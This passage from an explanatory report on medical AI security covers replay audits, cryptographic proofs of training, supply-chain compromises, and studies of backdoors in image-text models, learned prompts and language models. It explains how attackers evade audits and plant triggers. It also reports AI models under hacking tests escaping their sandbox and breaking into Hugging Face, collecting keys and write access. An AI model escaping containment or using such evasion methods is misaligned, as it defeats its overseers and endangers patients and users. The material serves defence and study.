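$$1-\frac{\binom{95}{20}}{\binom{100}{20}}=1-\frac{80\cdot79\cdot78\cdot77\cdot76}{100\cdot99\cdot98\cdot97\cdot96}\approx 0.68$$

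The fraction is the share of all possible samples of 20 that miss the five altered segments. For a fifth of the original computing cost, the auditor catches the attacker about two times in three. The chance depends heavily on how many segments the attacker altered:

| Segments replayed out of 100 | 1 altered | 5 altered | 10 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 90% |
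| 50 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 90 | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

An attacker therefore benefits from making the changes in as few segments as possible. One altered segment doesn't make the later ones fail, because the auditor starts each replay from the recorded checkpoint, and a segment that continues correctly from backdoored weights passes. The auditor should always replay the last segment and compare the result with the released file, because an attacker who swaps the model at the end of training doesn't need to alter anything else.

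The company must also finalize its records before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise it could prepare honest records for only the chosen segments. Xia and colleagues link the hashes of all the steps in a chain, which makes later edits detectable, and draw the random numbers only after the trainer has handed over the final hash.

The researchers also tried to improve on random sampling by replaying more of the steps with unusual changes in loss or unusually large or small weight updates. In a run of 100 steps, an attacker who had quadrupled the learning rate at five steps left clear signs. An auditor needed 12 replays for a 90 per cent chance of picking an altered step, compared with 37 under random sampling, and the audit took 135 seconds instead of 265. But when the attacker had skipped five updates, none of the skipped steps looked unusual. The auditor then needed 46 replays, and the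 audit took 38 per cent longer than with random sampling. The researchers knew which steps were altered when they chose these sample sizes, but a real auditor would not.

In a separate test on a model with 7 billion weights, the auditor sampled ten steps from a run of 100 and found a false record on the eighth step checked. The record listed the size of the weight update as zero, but it was about 0.085 when the auditor replayed the step. Other tests on real training runs detected skipped updates and a swapped batch of data. These tests used language models, and none included an attempt to plant a working backdoor.

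### Cryptographic proofs of training

To repeat a training run, the auditor must see the training data, which may be patients' records. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the private information it depends on. In a proof of training, the trainer first commits to the data and weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The trainer then turns the arithmetic of each training step into equations and proves that the committed values satisfy them. The auditor can check this proof without repeating the training or seeing the data.

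Proving that training was done correctly takes a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that it is much harder than proving one answer from a finished model, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on earlier ones. In an early example described in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), VeriML took 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second calculation for a small digit-recognition network. VeriML reduces the total proving time by proving only randomly selected steps.

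Kaizen, a 2024 system, can prove many steps of training an image network. Kaizen proves each step separately and then combines the proofs into one short proof, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects the reported resource requirements of Kaizen and similar systems. The table shows these alongside figures from two other papers discussed below.

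| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Training a logistic regression | 1,000 weights | 600 s, plus 3,690 s to commit |
| ZKAudit, 2024 | Training an image network | 3.5 million weights | 328 s per step |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Training an image network | 10.1 million weights | 882 s per step |
| *zkDL* | Training an 8-layer network | 10 million weights | Under 1 s per step |
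| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning a language model | Small added part only | 17–31 s per step |
| *zkLLMPoT* | One test of a finished language model | Up to 13 billion weights | 131 s at the largest size |

With 16 images in a batch, 20 passes through the company's 35,000 X-rays would take 43,750 steps. At Kaizen's speed, the proof would take about 447 days. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step with batches of 64, so proving the same 20 passes would take about three hours. The two systems proved different kinds of network, so neither estimate applies directly to an X-ray model, but the gap shows how much proving time depends on the network and the type of proof.

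Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove because most of the weights stay fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers all of each fine-tuning step, from the model's answer to the weight update. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step for a smaller set of added weights and 31.2 seconds for a larger one. At those speeds, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days on one machine. A laptop can check the finished proof in less than a fifth of a second.

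Liang and colleagues could handle a model with 13 billion weights because their method doesn't check the training. The trainer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Because the trainer commits first, it can't fit the model to the test or swap in a better one. But like any other held-out test, this one misses a backdoor unless the auditor happens to include the trigger. The time of 131 seconds is the sum of separately measured parts, run on artificial inputs.

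### What a perfect match leaves open

Suppose an analyst adds the bright square to 200 pneumonia X-rays and labels them "clear" before the company records its dataset. An auditor who exactly repeats the run gets the same weights, hash and backdoor. A cryptographic proof would also be valid, because the company did train the model on the data it recorded. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of poisoning from the attacks their system is meant to catch.

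| What the attacker did | Does an exact repeat expose it? |
|---|---|
| Trained on extra images missing from the record | Yes |
| Replaced the finished weights | Yes |
| Changed the order of the images | Yes, if the auditor generates the order from the agreed seed |
| Poisoned the images or labels before anyone recorded them | No |
| Altered a library that the auditor also uses | No |
| Planted a backdoor in the pretrained model | No |
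| Chose random values with a hidden pattern | No, if the auditor reuses them |

The library problem also applies to the auditing software. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, and an auditor who uses it to check Gensyn's model would reproduce any fault in that library.

Even so, an exact repeat gives investigators a reliable list of everything that went into the model. Donaghy and colleagues similarly say that their audit can't remove bias but can trace it to the declared data. If someone later discovers that a bright square changes the classifier's answers, the company can search the recorded images for squares, retrain without those images and see whether the backdoor disappears. Without a trustworthy record, it wouldn't know whether it had searched the right images.

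### Building the model again from other sources

An independent rebuild can catch some of what an exact repeat misses. A second team would export the X-rays again from the hospitals' archives, hire different radiologists to label them, get its software from another source and start from a different pretrained model. The analyst's 200 altered images would not be in the new training set unless the analyst had also changed the archives. A rebuild costs much more than a repeat, especially for labelling, and it will produce different weights, so comparing hashes is useless.

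Comparing the two models' accuracy instead is a weak check. The bright-square backdoor barely changed accuracy, and even two honestly trained models can reach the same score while making different mistakes. Suppose the original and the rebuild each classify 9,000 of 10,000 test X-rays correctly. They could make the same 1,000 mistakes and never disagree, or have no mistakes in common and disagree on 2,000 X-rays. If they had 700 mistakes in common, they would disagree on 600 X-rays, or 6 per cent.

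Those disagreements are more useful than the two accuracy figures. If the hospital runs both models on every new patient, the backdoored model should label a pneumonia X-ray with the bright square "clear", and the rebuild should usually label it "pneumonia". A radiologist who reviews every disagreement would then see that X-ray. At a disagreement rate of 6 per cent, a department that takes 200 X-rays a day would have about 12 to review, nearly all of them ordinary mistakes by one model or the other.

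A rebuild also gives the company an honestly trained model, which customers in the 2017 outsourcing experiments lacked. The company can then compare the rebuilt model's accuracy on each class with the original's.

These checks depend on the two models not sharing the compromised part, such as altered loss code or poisoned pretrained weights. Teams that download from the same few public sites may be less independent than they think.

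### Repeating runs on patients' data

The exact repeats described above used language models and a general-purpose image network. A hospital would also have to solve the problem of access, because Xia and colleagues' auditor must see both the checkpoints and the batches of training data. The auditor could work inside the hospital's own data lake and would need to bring out only a yes or no, and perhaps the number of the segment that failed. That output would leave almost no room to hide stolen scans.

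Researchers need access to the training data to repeat published work on medical AI. Several of the backdoor studies used collections that other researchers can obtain, such as the National Institutes of Health X-rays and the MIMIC-III intensive care records. If a model was trained on one hospital's private scans, an outsider can't repeat the run even with the complete code.

The same data and code can also lead to different findings. In Tamang's tests on clean photographs, the random seed alone determined whether activation clustering raised any false alarms, so a second team running the experiment once could have reported either result. Measuring this variation takes several runs with different seeds, because an exact repeat would only confirm the run already recorded.

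## Protecting the machines, software and data used for training, 2022 to 2026

Repeating a training run cannot expose poisoned images or altered software that were there before the company made its record. Keeping them out depends largely on ordinary computer security, which covers who can log in, what software the machines install, and which changes are recorded. Between 2022 and 2026, attackers compromised two widely used software packages and a site where developers share models. In the same period, a company accused an intern of sabotaging a training project. The companies and investigators involved reported no backdoored models, but some of the intruders had the access needed to make one.

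### Malicious code in software packages

PyTorch is a widely used library for building and training neural networks. For five days in December 2022, anyone who installed its nightly version (a test version updated daily) on Linux with the standard installer also received a malicious program. The nightly version needs a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own site. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, and the installer gave PyPI priority.

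According to PyTorch, the program read the computer's name, its environment variables (settings that often include passwords), the user's login keys for other machines and up to 1,000 files from the home folder, and sent them to the attacker. It ran only if the user's code loaded the package, and the stable version of PyTorch was unaffected. PyTorch reported no altered models. But a stolen login key could give the attacker access to the computers where a victim kept training data and checkpoints, so a victim who only uninstalled the package could not rule out later changes to those files.

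Ultralytics makes popular software for finding and outlining objects in images. In December 2024, an attacker added malicious code to four of its releases. The project's own automated build system published the first two after the attacker tampered with files it reused between builds. The attacker uploaded the other two with an unrevoked access token, which works like a password. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that investigators could tell the two methods apart because PyPI publishes signed records of how a release was produced. The first two releases had these records, so the malicious code must have been in the source code or entered during the build. The other two had no such records and no matching activity in the source code repository.

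Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that most of the malicious code mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers, but one release sent victims' environment variables to the attacker. The attacker's log recorded 50 Linux sessions in 43 seconds. Forty-four were automated jobs on GitHub, and the other six were on Amazon SageMaker and Google Colab, which people use to train models.

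The researchers saw no sign of a malicious model file. However, the first two releases altered the source file that defines the model, and the same access would have let the attacker change the loss calculation, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did in their experiments. That change would have been harder to notice than mining, which uses a lot of computing power. Colab banned some users for suspected abuse, but a few extra terms in the loss would probably not have led to such bans.

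### Alleged sabotage by an intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for allegedly interfering with AI training tasks. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, describes social media posts claiming that the intern had inserted code and changed settings on a group of graphics processors, causing up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance said that rumours about the scale of the loss were seriously exaggerated and that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

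ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. It alleges that the intern, unhappy with how the company allocated resources, tampered with a research project's code in June and July (TechNode, 2024). The former intern has repeatedly denied this.

According to ByteDance, someone with a legitimate account disrupted training over two months. This allegedly wasted computing time but did not put hidden behaviour in a finished model. An attacker who wanted a backdoor would have had a reason to keep the training runs working normally.

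### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public site where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. The models were apparently trying to do well on the test, not to damage files.

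Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruders got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and made it run their code. They then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal groups of computers. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and checked that its own software packages were clean. A later statement from the company, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that the only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test.

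The intruders could change some files as well as read them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog analysis of the companies' statements, points out that they obtained write permissions and got into a few source code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes that reached users. An attacker with write access to a popular pretrained model could pass a backdoor to every product built on it, so a medical company needs its own way to check the weights it downloads.

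### Files that run code when someone opens them

A model file can be dangerous even if nobody has tampered with its weights. Files in Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save models, can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads them. A hospital that loaded a malicious file to test it for backdoors could lose control of the computer before the test began.

MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging AI, had this kind of weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a function in versions up to 1.5.0 that unpacked pickled data without security checks and could run an attacker's code. The flaw is rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. No fix was available at first, but Mend.io's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025), an entry in the software company's database, recommends updating to version 1.5.1. vuln.today's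 *Monai CVE-2025-58756* (2025) lists a second flaw of the same type with the same score, and notes that code demonstrating an attack is public.

These advisories describe software flaws, not attacks on hospitals. The flaws matter for training because MONAI runs on the machines that hold the scans. Malicious code running there could read the data, change the labels and overwrite the checkpoints, if the user's account has permission to do so.

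### Backdoors in clinical products

None of these incidents was a backdoor in a clinical product. The medical backdoors described earlier were researchers' experiments, and the hospital scenarios from Abtahi and colleagues are hypothetical.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, since an attack might go unnoticed for a long time. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a backdoored system that passed normal validation could run for 6 to 24 months before anyone discovered the backdoor, partly because its errors might resemble known differences in care between groups of patients. This estimate is based on expert judgement, as there are no confirmed cases to measure.

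### What each control can stop

| Control | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts and two-person approval | One person changing data, labels or code alone | Two people working together, or a careless approver |
| Isolated training jobs | Malicious code sending out data or passwords | Changes to the model inside the job |
| Pinned and scanned dependencies | A malicious new release installing itself | A release that was already malicious when the company chose it |
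| Safe weight formats | Code that runs when someone opens a model file | A backdoor in the weights |
| Dataset hashes | Changes to images or labels after hashing | Earlier changes |
| Signed checkpoints | A swapped model file | A backdoored model that the official system trained and signed |
| Logs that the training team cannot edit | An insider hiding what they did | Actions that the system doesn't record |

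Two-person approval would make sabotage of the kind ByteDance alleges harder, because a colleague would have to read the altered code before it ran. It works less well for images, because nobody can inspect every one closely. If ten of 1,000 newly uploaded scans have been altered, an approver who opens 50 has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and would still have to recognise the alteration.

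Separate accounts limit what an attacker can do with one stolen password, but only if the company also keeps track of its keys. At Hugging Face, access controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of passwords and keys, but the intruders still read one stored item containing 136 keys. PyPI recommends credentials that expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. The token used in the Ultralytics attack may have been left over from before the project adopted them.

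An isolated training job can read its dataset and write checkpoints but cannot connect to the internet. The malicious PyTorch program could still have read the login keys on an isolated machine, but it couldn't have sent them anywhere. A company would have to block DNS queries as well as web traffic, because the program hid the stolen data in these queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI's test environment had no open internet connection, but it could reach a server that supplied software packages, and Forlini reports that the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that server's software. A training job is safer if staff install all its software beforehand and then cut off its access to the package server too.

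Isolation does not stop a model from carrying patients' scans out in its weights, since somebody eventually exports the model on purpose.

Pinning means listing the exact version and hash of every library, so that the installer rejects any other file. This would have kept out the false torchtriton, and a company that had pinned an older version of Ultralytics would not have received the miner. But a company that pinned one of the malicious releases would have kept reinstalling it. Waiting a week before adopting any new release would have avoided both attacks. It would also delay security fixes such as MONAI 1.5.1 by a week, so the company needs a way to approve urgent ones sooner.

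Scanners can search packages and model files for suspicious code, but they also raise false alarms. After the Ultralytics attack, scanners on Hugging Face flagged several of the project's models. Schulz and colleagues concluded that the only cause of these warnings was a common Python function, which the models used legitimately.

Safe weight formats, such as safetensors, store only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so no instructions can run when someone loads the file. But a backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, so these formats preserve it unchanged.

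### One model's provenance record

An invented hospital wants a model that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans. In April, it trains the model on 8,000 scans from its own archive. A provenance record is a signed account of which data, code and machines produced a model. The hospital's has five entries:

| Entry | Contents | Hash | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 8,000 scans and their labels | 5c1e | Imaging archive team |
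| Software | Training code and the exact version of every library | 90b2 | Two engineers |
| Starting weights | A pretrained model and its source | d7f4 | Two engineers |
| Training run | The three hashes above, the random seed, the machine, the dates and the final checkpoint | 3ea8 (checkpoint) | Training system |
| Release | Test results for the final checkpoint | 3ea8 (checkpoint) | Head of clinical safety |

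The hashes in the table are invented and shortened. SHA-256, a common method, produces hashes of 64 characters. Changing one pixel in an image gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

The hospital first calculates a hash for each scan and then combines them:

$$H=h\big(h(x_1)\,\Vert\,h(x_2)\,\Vert\,\cdots\,\Vert\,h(x_n)\big)$$

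Here $x_i$ is a scan together with its label, $h$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ joins one hash to the end of another. If anyone later changes a scan or a label, $H$ changes too. If the hospital keeps the individual hashes, it can also find which of the 8,000 labelled scans changed.

In May, an attacker steals an engineer's password and replaces the finished checkpoint with a backdoored one. The new model has the same design and almost the same accuracy, so retesting might not reveal the swap. But the hospital calculates the file's hash before installing the model. The hash is b06d instead of the expected 3ea8, so the installation stops.

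The attacker could change 3ea8 to b06d in the record, but the signatures would then fail. An unsigned hash gives much less protection, because anyone who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace the hash beside it. The key used to sign checkpoints must also be inaccessible to the engineers' accounts and to the code running in the training job, because an attacker who took over either could otherwise sign a backdoored model.

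Someone also has to make the comparison and act on the result. Apparently nobody had done this for the mismatched model file that Gu and colleagues found in 2017.

### A poisoned scan with a valid hash

Suppose instead that a technician with permission to add scans uploads 40 altered ones in March, a month before training. Each shows bleeding, has a small mark in one corner and carries the label "normal". In April, the archive team exports the 8,000 scans, including these 40, and calculates the hash 5c1e.

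| Check | Swapped checkpoint | 40 poisoned scans |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hash | Matches | Matches |
| Checkpoint hash | Does not match | Matches |
| Signatures on the record | Valid | Valid |
| Result | The hospital rejects the file | The hospital installs a backdoored model |

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since somebody first calculated its hash, but not that the file was trustworthy at that point.

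The hospital can narrow this gap by having the scanner sign a hash of every image when it takes the picture. The 40 altered scans would then not match their signed hashes. Staff usually remove names and record numbers before training, which changes the file, so the scanner would have to hash the picture separately from the patient's details. The signature still would not cover the label, which a person adds later, and the scanner would also sign an image that included a real object placed beside the patient.

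### Finding out who changed what

Suppose a radiologist notices several missed bleeds in September and suspects the model. The provenance record lists the scans the hospital used, and the archive's log records who uploaded each one and when. If all the altered scans came from one account, the hospital can remove everything that account uploaded, check it against the originals and retrain the model.

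This works only if the technician could not edit the log. One protection is to link the entries in a chain of hashes, as Xia and colleagues did with training steps:

$$c_i=h\big(c_{i-1}\,\Vert\,e_i\big)$$

Here $e_i$ is the latest entry and $c_i$ is a hash that depends on it and on everything before it. An administrator who controls the whole log could still delete an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain, so a separate team or an outside service should regularly save a copy of the latest $c_i$. In the Ultralytics case, investigators could compare the releases with public logs outside the project's control. Hugging Face reconstructed the July 2026 break-in from more than 17,000 recorded events.

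Abtahi and colleagues note that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable patient records for unusual patterns that could indicate an attack, because they worry about breaking privacy rules. A log of uploads that contains only staff accounts, times and hashes should be easier to search, because it doesn't reveal patients' names or diagnoses.

Another safeguard, proposed by Abtahi and colleagues, is to run the current model alongside its two predecessors and have radiologists review cases on which the models disagree. If the hospital trained the previous version in February, before the technician's upload, that version should still flag the bleeds that the new one misses. The proposal is untested, and it would fail if the technician had already been adding altered scans when the hospital trained the older versions.

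When the hospital reports the attack, it can use the codes in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Tamang identifies three that apply to poisoned medical images: AML.T0020 (poisoning of training data), AML.T0059 (damage to a dataset's integrity) and AML.T0018 (a backdoored model). All three would apply to the technician's 40 scans. Only AML.T0018 would apply to the swapped checkpoint, because nobody touched the data. An investigator who saw only that code would know to check the weights first, along with the accounts that could replace them.

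Shared codes also help hospitals compare incidents and plan for them. Tamang cites November 2025 guidance from the cybersecurity group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations. The guidance treats model poisoning and data corruption as threats that need their own incident-response plans.

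## Pretrained medical models and language models, 2024 to 2026

Checking a pretrained model's hash cannot reveal a backdoor that was in the model when its publisher released it, and every hospital that downloads the model gets the same backdoor. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a vendor of medical models in which 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples affect 50 to 200 institutions at once.

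An attacker can backdoor a pretrained model without breaking into the vendor's systems. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, divide the life of a pretrained model into training, release and deployment, and consider release the most vulnerable stage. Anyone can download a genuine model, add a backdoor and upload the result to a public site as a version adapted to some medical task. The attacker pays only for the adaptation, because the original developer has already paid for the expensive training.

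### Matching images with words

Many pretrained medical models have two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector. The model compares an image vector $u$ with a text vector $v$ by their cosine similarity, which is highest when the two point in the same direction:

$$\operatorname{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

To classify an X-ray, the model compares it with a sentence for each possible answer, such as "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia" and "a normal chest X-ray", and chooses the closest. A hospital can therefore use the model for a new task with few or no labelled images.

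MedCLIP is a model of this type for chest X-rays. Many medical collections contain images without reports or reports without images, so its developers matched any X-ray with any report that had the same label. This makes more use of scarce data, but one wrong label can create many wrong matches. For example, if 16 of the 32 reports in a training batch describe a normal chest, the training code matches a pneumonia X-ray labeled "normal" with all 16.

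Jin and colleagues exploited this by adding a trigger to some X-rays and changing their labels. Before that step, they altered the image encoder so that it would treat triggered images differently. For each image, the altered encoder minimised

$$-5\operatorname{sim}(c,c')+\operatorname{sim}(b,b')$$

Here $c$ and $b$ are the original encoder's vectors for the clean and triggered versions of the image, and $c'$ and $b'$ are the altered encoder's. The first term keeps the vectors for clean images where they were, and the second pushes the vectors for triggered images away from their original positions.

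They tested the combined attack on two public collections, with two image encoder designs. The low-frequency trigger is similar to the one Feng and colleagues used on skin and CT images.

| Test images and trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays, white square | 79–80% | 99% |
| COVID-19 X-rays, low-frequency change | 74–77% | 99–100% |
| Pneumonia X-rays, black square | 71–75% | 47–63% |
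| Pneumonia X-rays, low-frequency change | 72% | 99–100% |

The black square trigger mostly failed. The pneumonia collection has two equally common classes, so even a model without a backdoor would put about half the images in the attacker's class. The comparison also covers only attacked models, so it is hard to say how much the attack reduced clean accuracy. In a separate test with ten classes, altering the encoder without changing any labels reduced clean accuracy only from 55 to about 54 per cent, while accuracy on triggered images fell to 21 per cent with a square and 13 per cent with the low-frequency change.

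Three defences did little against the white square. Distorting each new image reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8 to 98.1 per cent. A detector trained on 100 pairs of clean and backdoored classifiers was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Masking suspicious parts of an image reduced accuracy on clean images to 37 per cent.

It is unclear how much poisoned data the attack needs, because Jin and colleagues give the share of mislabelled data as 0.05 per cent in their abstract, 0.5 per cent in their results for the low-frequency trigger and 5 per cent in their conclusion.

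### A backdoor in a learned prompt

A hospital can also adapt a two-encoder model through prompt learning, which keeps both encoders frozen. The training code replaces the hand-written words around each class name with a few vectors, called the prompt, and adjusts them on a small set of labelled images. The method suits hospitals because it needs little data and computing power.

Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in the prompt. In their scenario, a hospital sends a few labelled images to an outside service, which returns a prompt tailored to the hospital's task. A dishonest service trains the prompt $p$ together with a faint noise pattern $\delta$:

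$$\min_{p,\,\delta}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D}L\big(f_p(x),\,y\big)+\sum_{x\in P}L\big(f_p(T_\delta(x)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

$D$ and $P$ are the clean and poisoned images, as before. The trigger $T_\delta$ adds a small visible patch in one corner and the noise, which changes each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

A backdoored prompt can change the model's output without changing the encoders because it moves the text vectors that the model compares with each image. In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, so its direction is an angle, and the model chooses the text vector whose angle is nearest the image's. A clean prompt puts "pneumonia" at 60° and "normal" at 10°, and the backdoored prompt moves them to 70° and 20°.

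| X-ray | Angle | Answer with the honest prompt | Answer with the backdoored prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 60° | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Normal | 10° | Normal | Normal |
| Pneumonia with the trigger | 40° | Pneumonia | Normal |

The image encoder produces the same three angles in both cases, but the dividing line between the answers has moved from 35° to 45°. This changes the answer for the triggered X-ray but not for either clean one.

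Hanif and colleagues tested four pretrained models on six collections, three of chest X-rays and three of microscope images of tissue, with 32 training images per class. The attack changed only 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters. On the X-rays it succeeded 96.5 to 100 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean images usually stayed close to that of a prompt trained without the backdoor, but for MedCLIP on one collection it fell from 58.5 to 47.2 per cent, a drop that a hospital would have noticed if it had trained its own prompt for comparison.

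Checking the hash of the pretrained model doesn't help here, because the model is genuine. The hospital's provenance record would need a separate entry for the prompt, listing the images and code used to produce it.

### Moving an infected prompt, and repairing it

Prompts are small files that developers can easily share. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) reused prompts and triggers made for one model on another without changing them. For each transfer, they measured how far clean accuracy and attack success fell below those of a prompt trained directly on the second model.

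The success rate of backdoors made for MedCLIP fell by less than 10 percentage points on BioMedCLIP, a model trained on a wider range of medical images, but backdoors made for BioMedCLIP were considerably weaker on MedCLIP. Between two tissue models, PLIP and QuiltNet, the result depended on the images. On a collection of digestive tissue images, the attack worked almost as well after the move, but accuracy on clean images fell substantially. A hospital that tried a backdoored prompt on its own images might reject it for poor accuracy without suspecting an attack.

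The defence that Khan and colleagues propose, DePLe, trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images while pushing it away from the suspect one:

$$\min_{p}\;L_{\text{clean}}(p)-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\lVert t_i-t'_i\rVert^2$$

$C$ is the number of classes, and $t_i$ and $t'_i$ are the text vectors that the new and suspect prompts produce for class $i$. The encoders stay frozen. Each row of the table covers three collections of images:

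| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 99.1–99.6% | 5.1–33.4% | +2.0 to +7.0 points |
| BioMedCLIP | 99.6–100% | 30.8–54.4% | −5.9 to −0.7 points |
| PLIP | 96.4–98.2% | 21.2–46.6% | +0.3 to +6.5 points |
| QuiltNet | 82.0–95.5% | 51.6–66.6% | +0.2 to +6.9 points |

The best result, an attack success rate of 5.1 per cent, would satisfy many hospitals, but the worst, 66.6 per cent on one tissue collection, would not. The repaired QuiltNet classified 96.2 per cent of clean images correctly, so ordinary mistakes can explain very little of the higher rate.

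Simpler defences that blur, compress or otherwise alter each new image usually did worse. Khan and colleagues tried four, and none brought the attack's success rate below 52 per cent for MedCLIP on COVID-19 X-rays. One reduced PLIP's accuracy on clean images in a tissue collection from 87.8 to 25.9 per cent.

A defender with clean labelled images could also discard the suspect prompt and train a new one from scratch. Khan and colleagues report that this loses the gain in clean accuracy, but they don't report how often the trigger would still work, so it is unclear how much of DePLe's protection comes from pushing away from the old prompt and how much from retraining. They leave attackers who know about the defence to future work.

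They also found that triggered images did not form a single cluster, probably because part of the backdoor's effect comes from the text prompt. Activation clustering, which looks for such a cluster among the image representations, may therefore miss this kind of backdoor.

### 250 documents in a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from very large amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents. Researchers used to express the amount of text an attacker would need to plant as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safe, because even 0.1 per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text.

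*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They followed the common practice of using about 20 tokens of text per weight, so larger models received more text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the text.

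Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the ones before it. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

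The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If the attack had required the same share of the largest model's text as of the smallest's, it would have taken about 5,400 documents.

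As controls, the researchers compared each model's text with and without the trigger and trained every configuration with three random seeds. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They then tested a different backdoor, which made an English text continue in German, and checked that similar-looking phrases did not set it off. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples when their share ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

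The pattern also held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Models learned the German backdoor more slowly when many poisoned examples were packed into the same batches. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned examples, which would explain why the amount of clean text between those steps matters so little.

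The researchers note that they did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the later stages that turn a language model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor in their experiments. They also say that more complicated behaviour may need more examples. None of the models was medical, and a doctor would notice gibberish immediately, so the result is stronger evidence about how backdoors scale than about how easily someone could plant subtle medical errors.

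### False medical claims without a trigger

An attacker may not need a trigger to make a language model give bad medical advice. If someone fills part of the training text with articles falsely claiming that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, the model could repeat the claim to anyone who asks about the drug.

This makes the attack easier to find than a backdoor, because a tester only has to ask the right question. But there are far more medical questions than any test can include. Even if one of 1,000 test questions concerns the drug, a wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

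The finding about 250 documents may not apply to this kind of poison. In Souly and colleagues' work, nothing in the clean text contradicted the response paired with the trigger. True articles about a drug contradict false ones, so the proportion of false articles about that drug could matter even if the total size of the training set doesn't.

One possible defence is to check a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between drugs, diseases and treatments. Abtahi and colleagues recommend such systems, which could flag advice to combine two drugs that patients must not take together. The check can work even if nobody knows how the error got into the model. However, it can catch only mistakes about recorded relationships, and new or disputed treatments are the least likely to be recorded. Abtahi and colleagues cite an accuracy of up to 80.5 per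 cent in predicting diabetes as evidence that systems with built-in medical rules can perform well, but that figure doesn't measure resistance to an attack.

### From 250 documents to a general rule for healthcare

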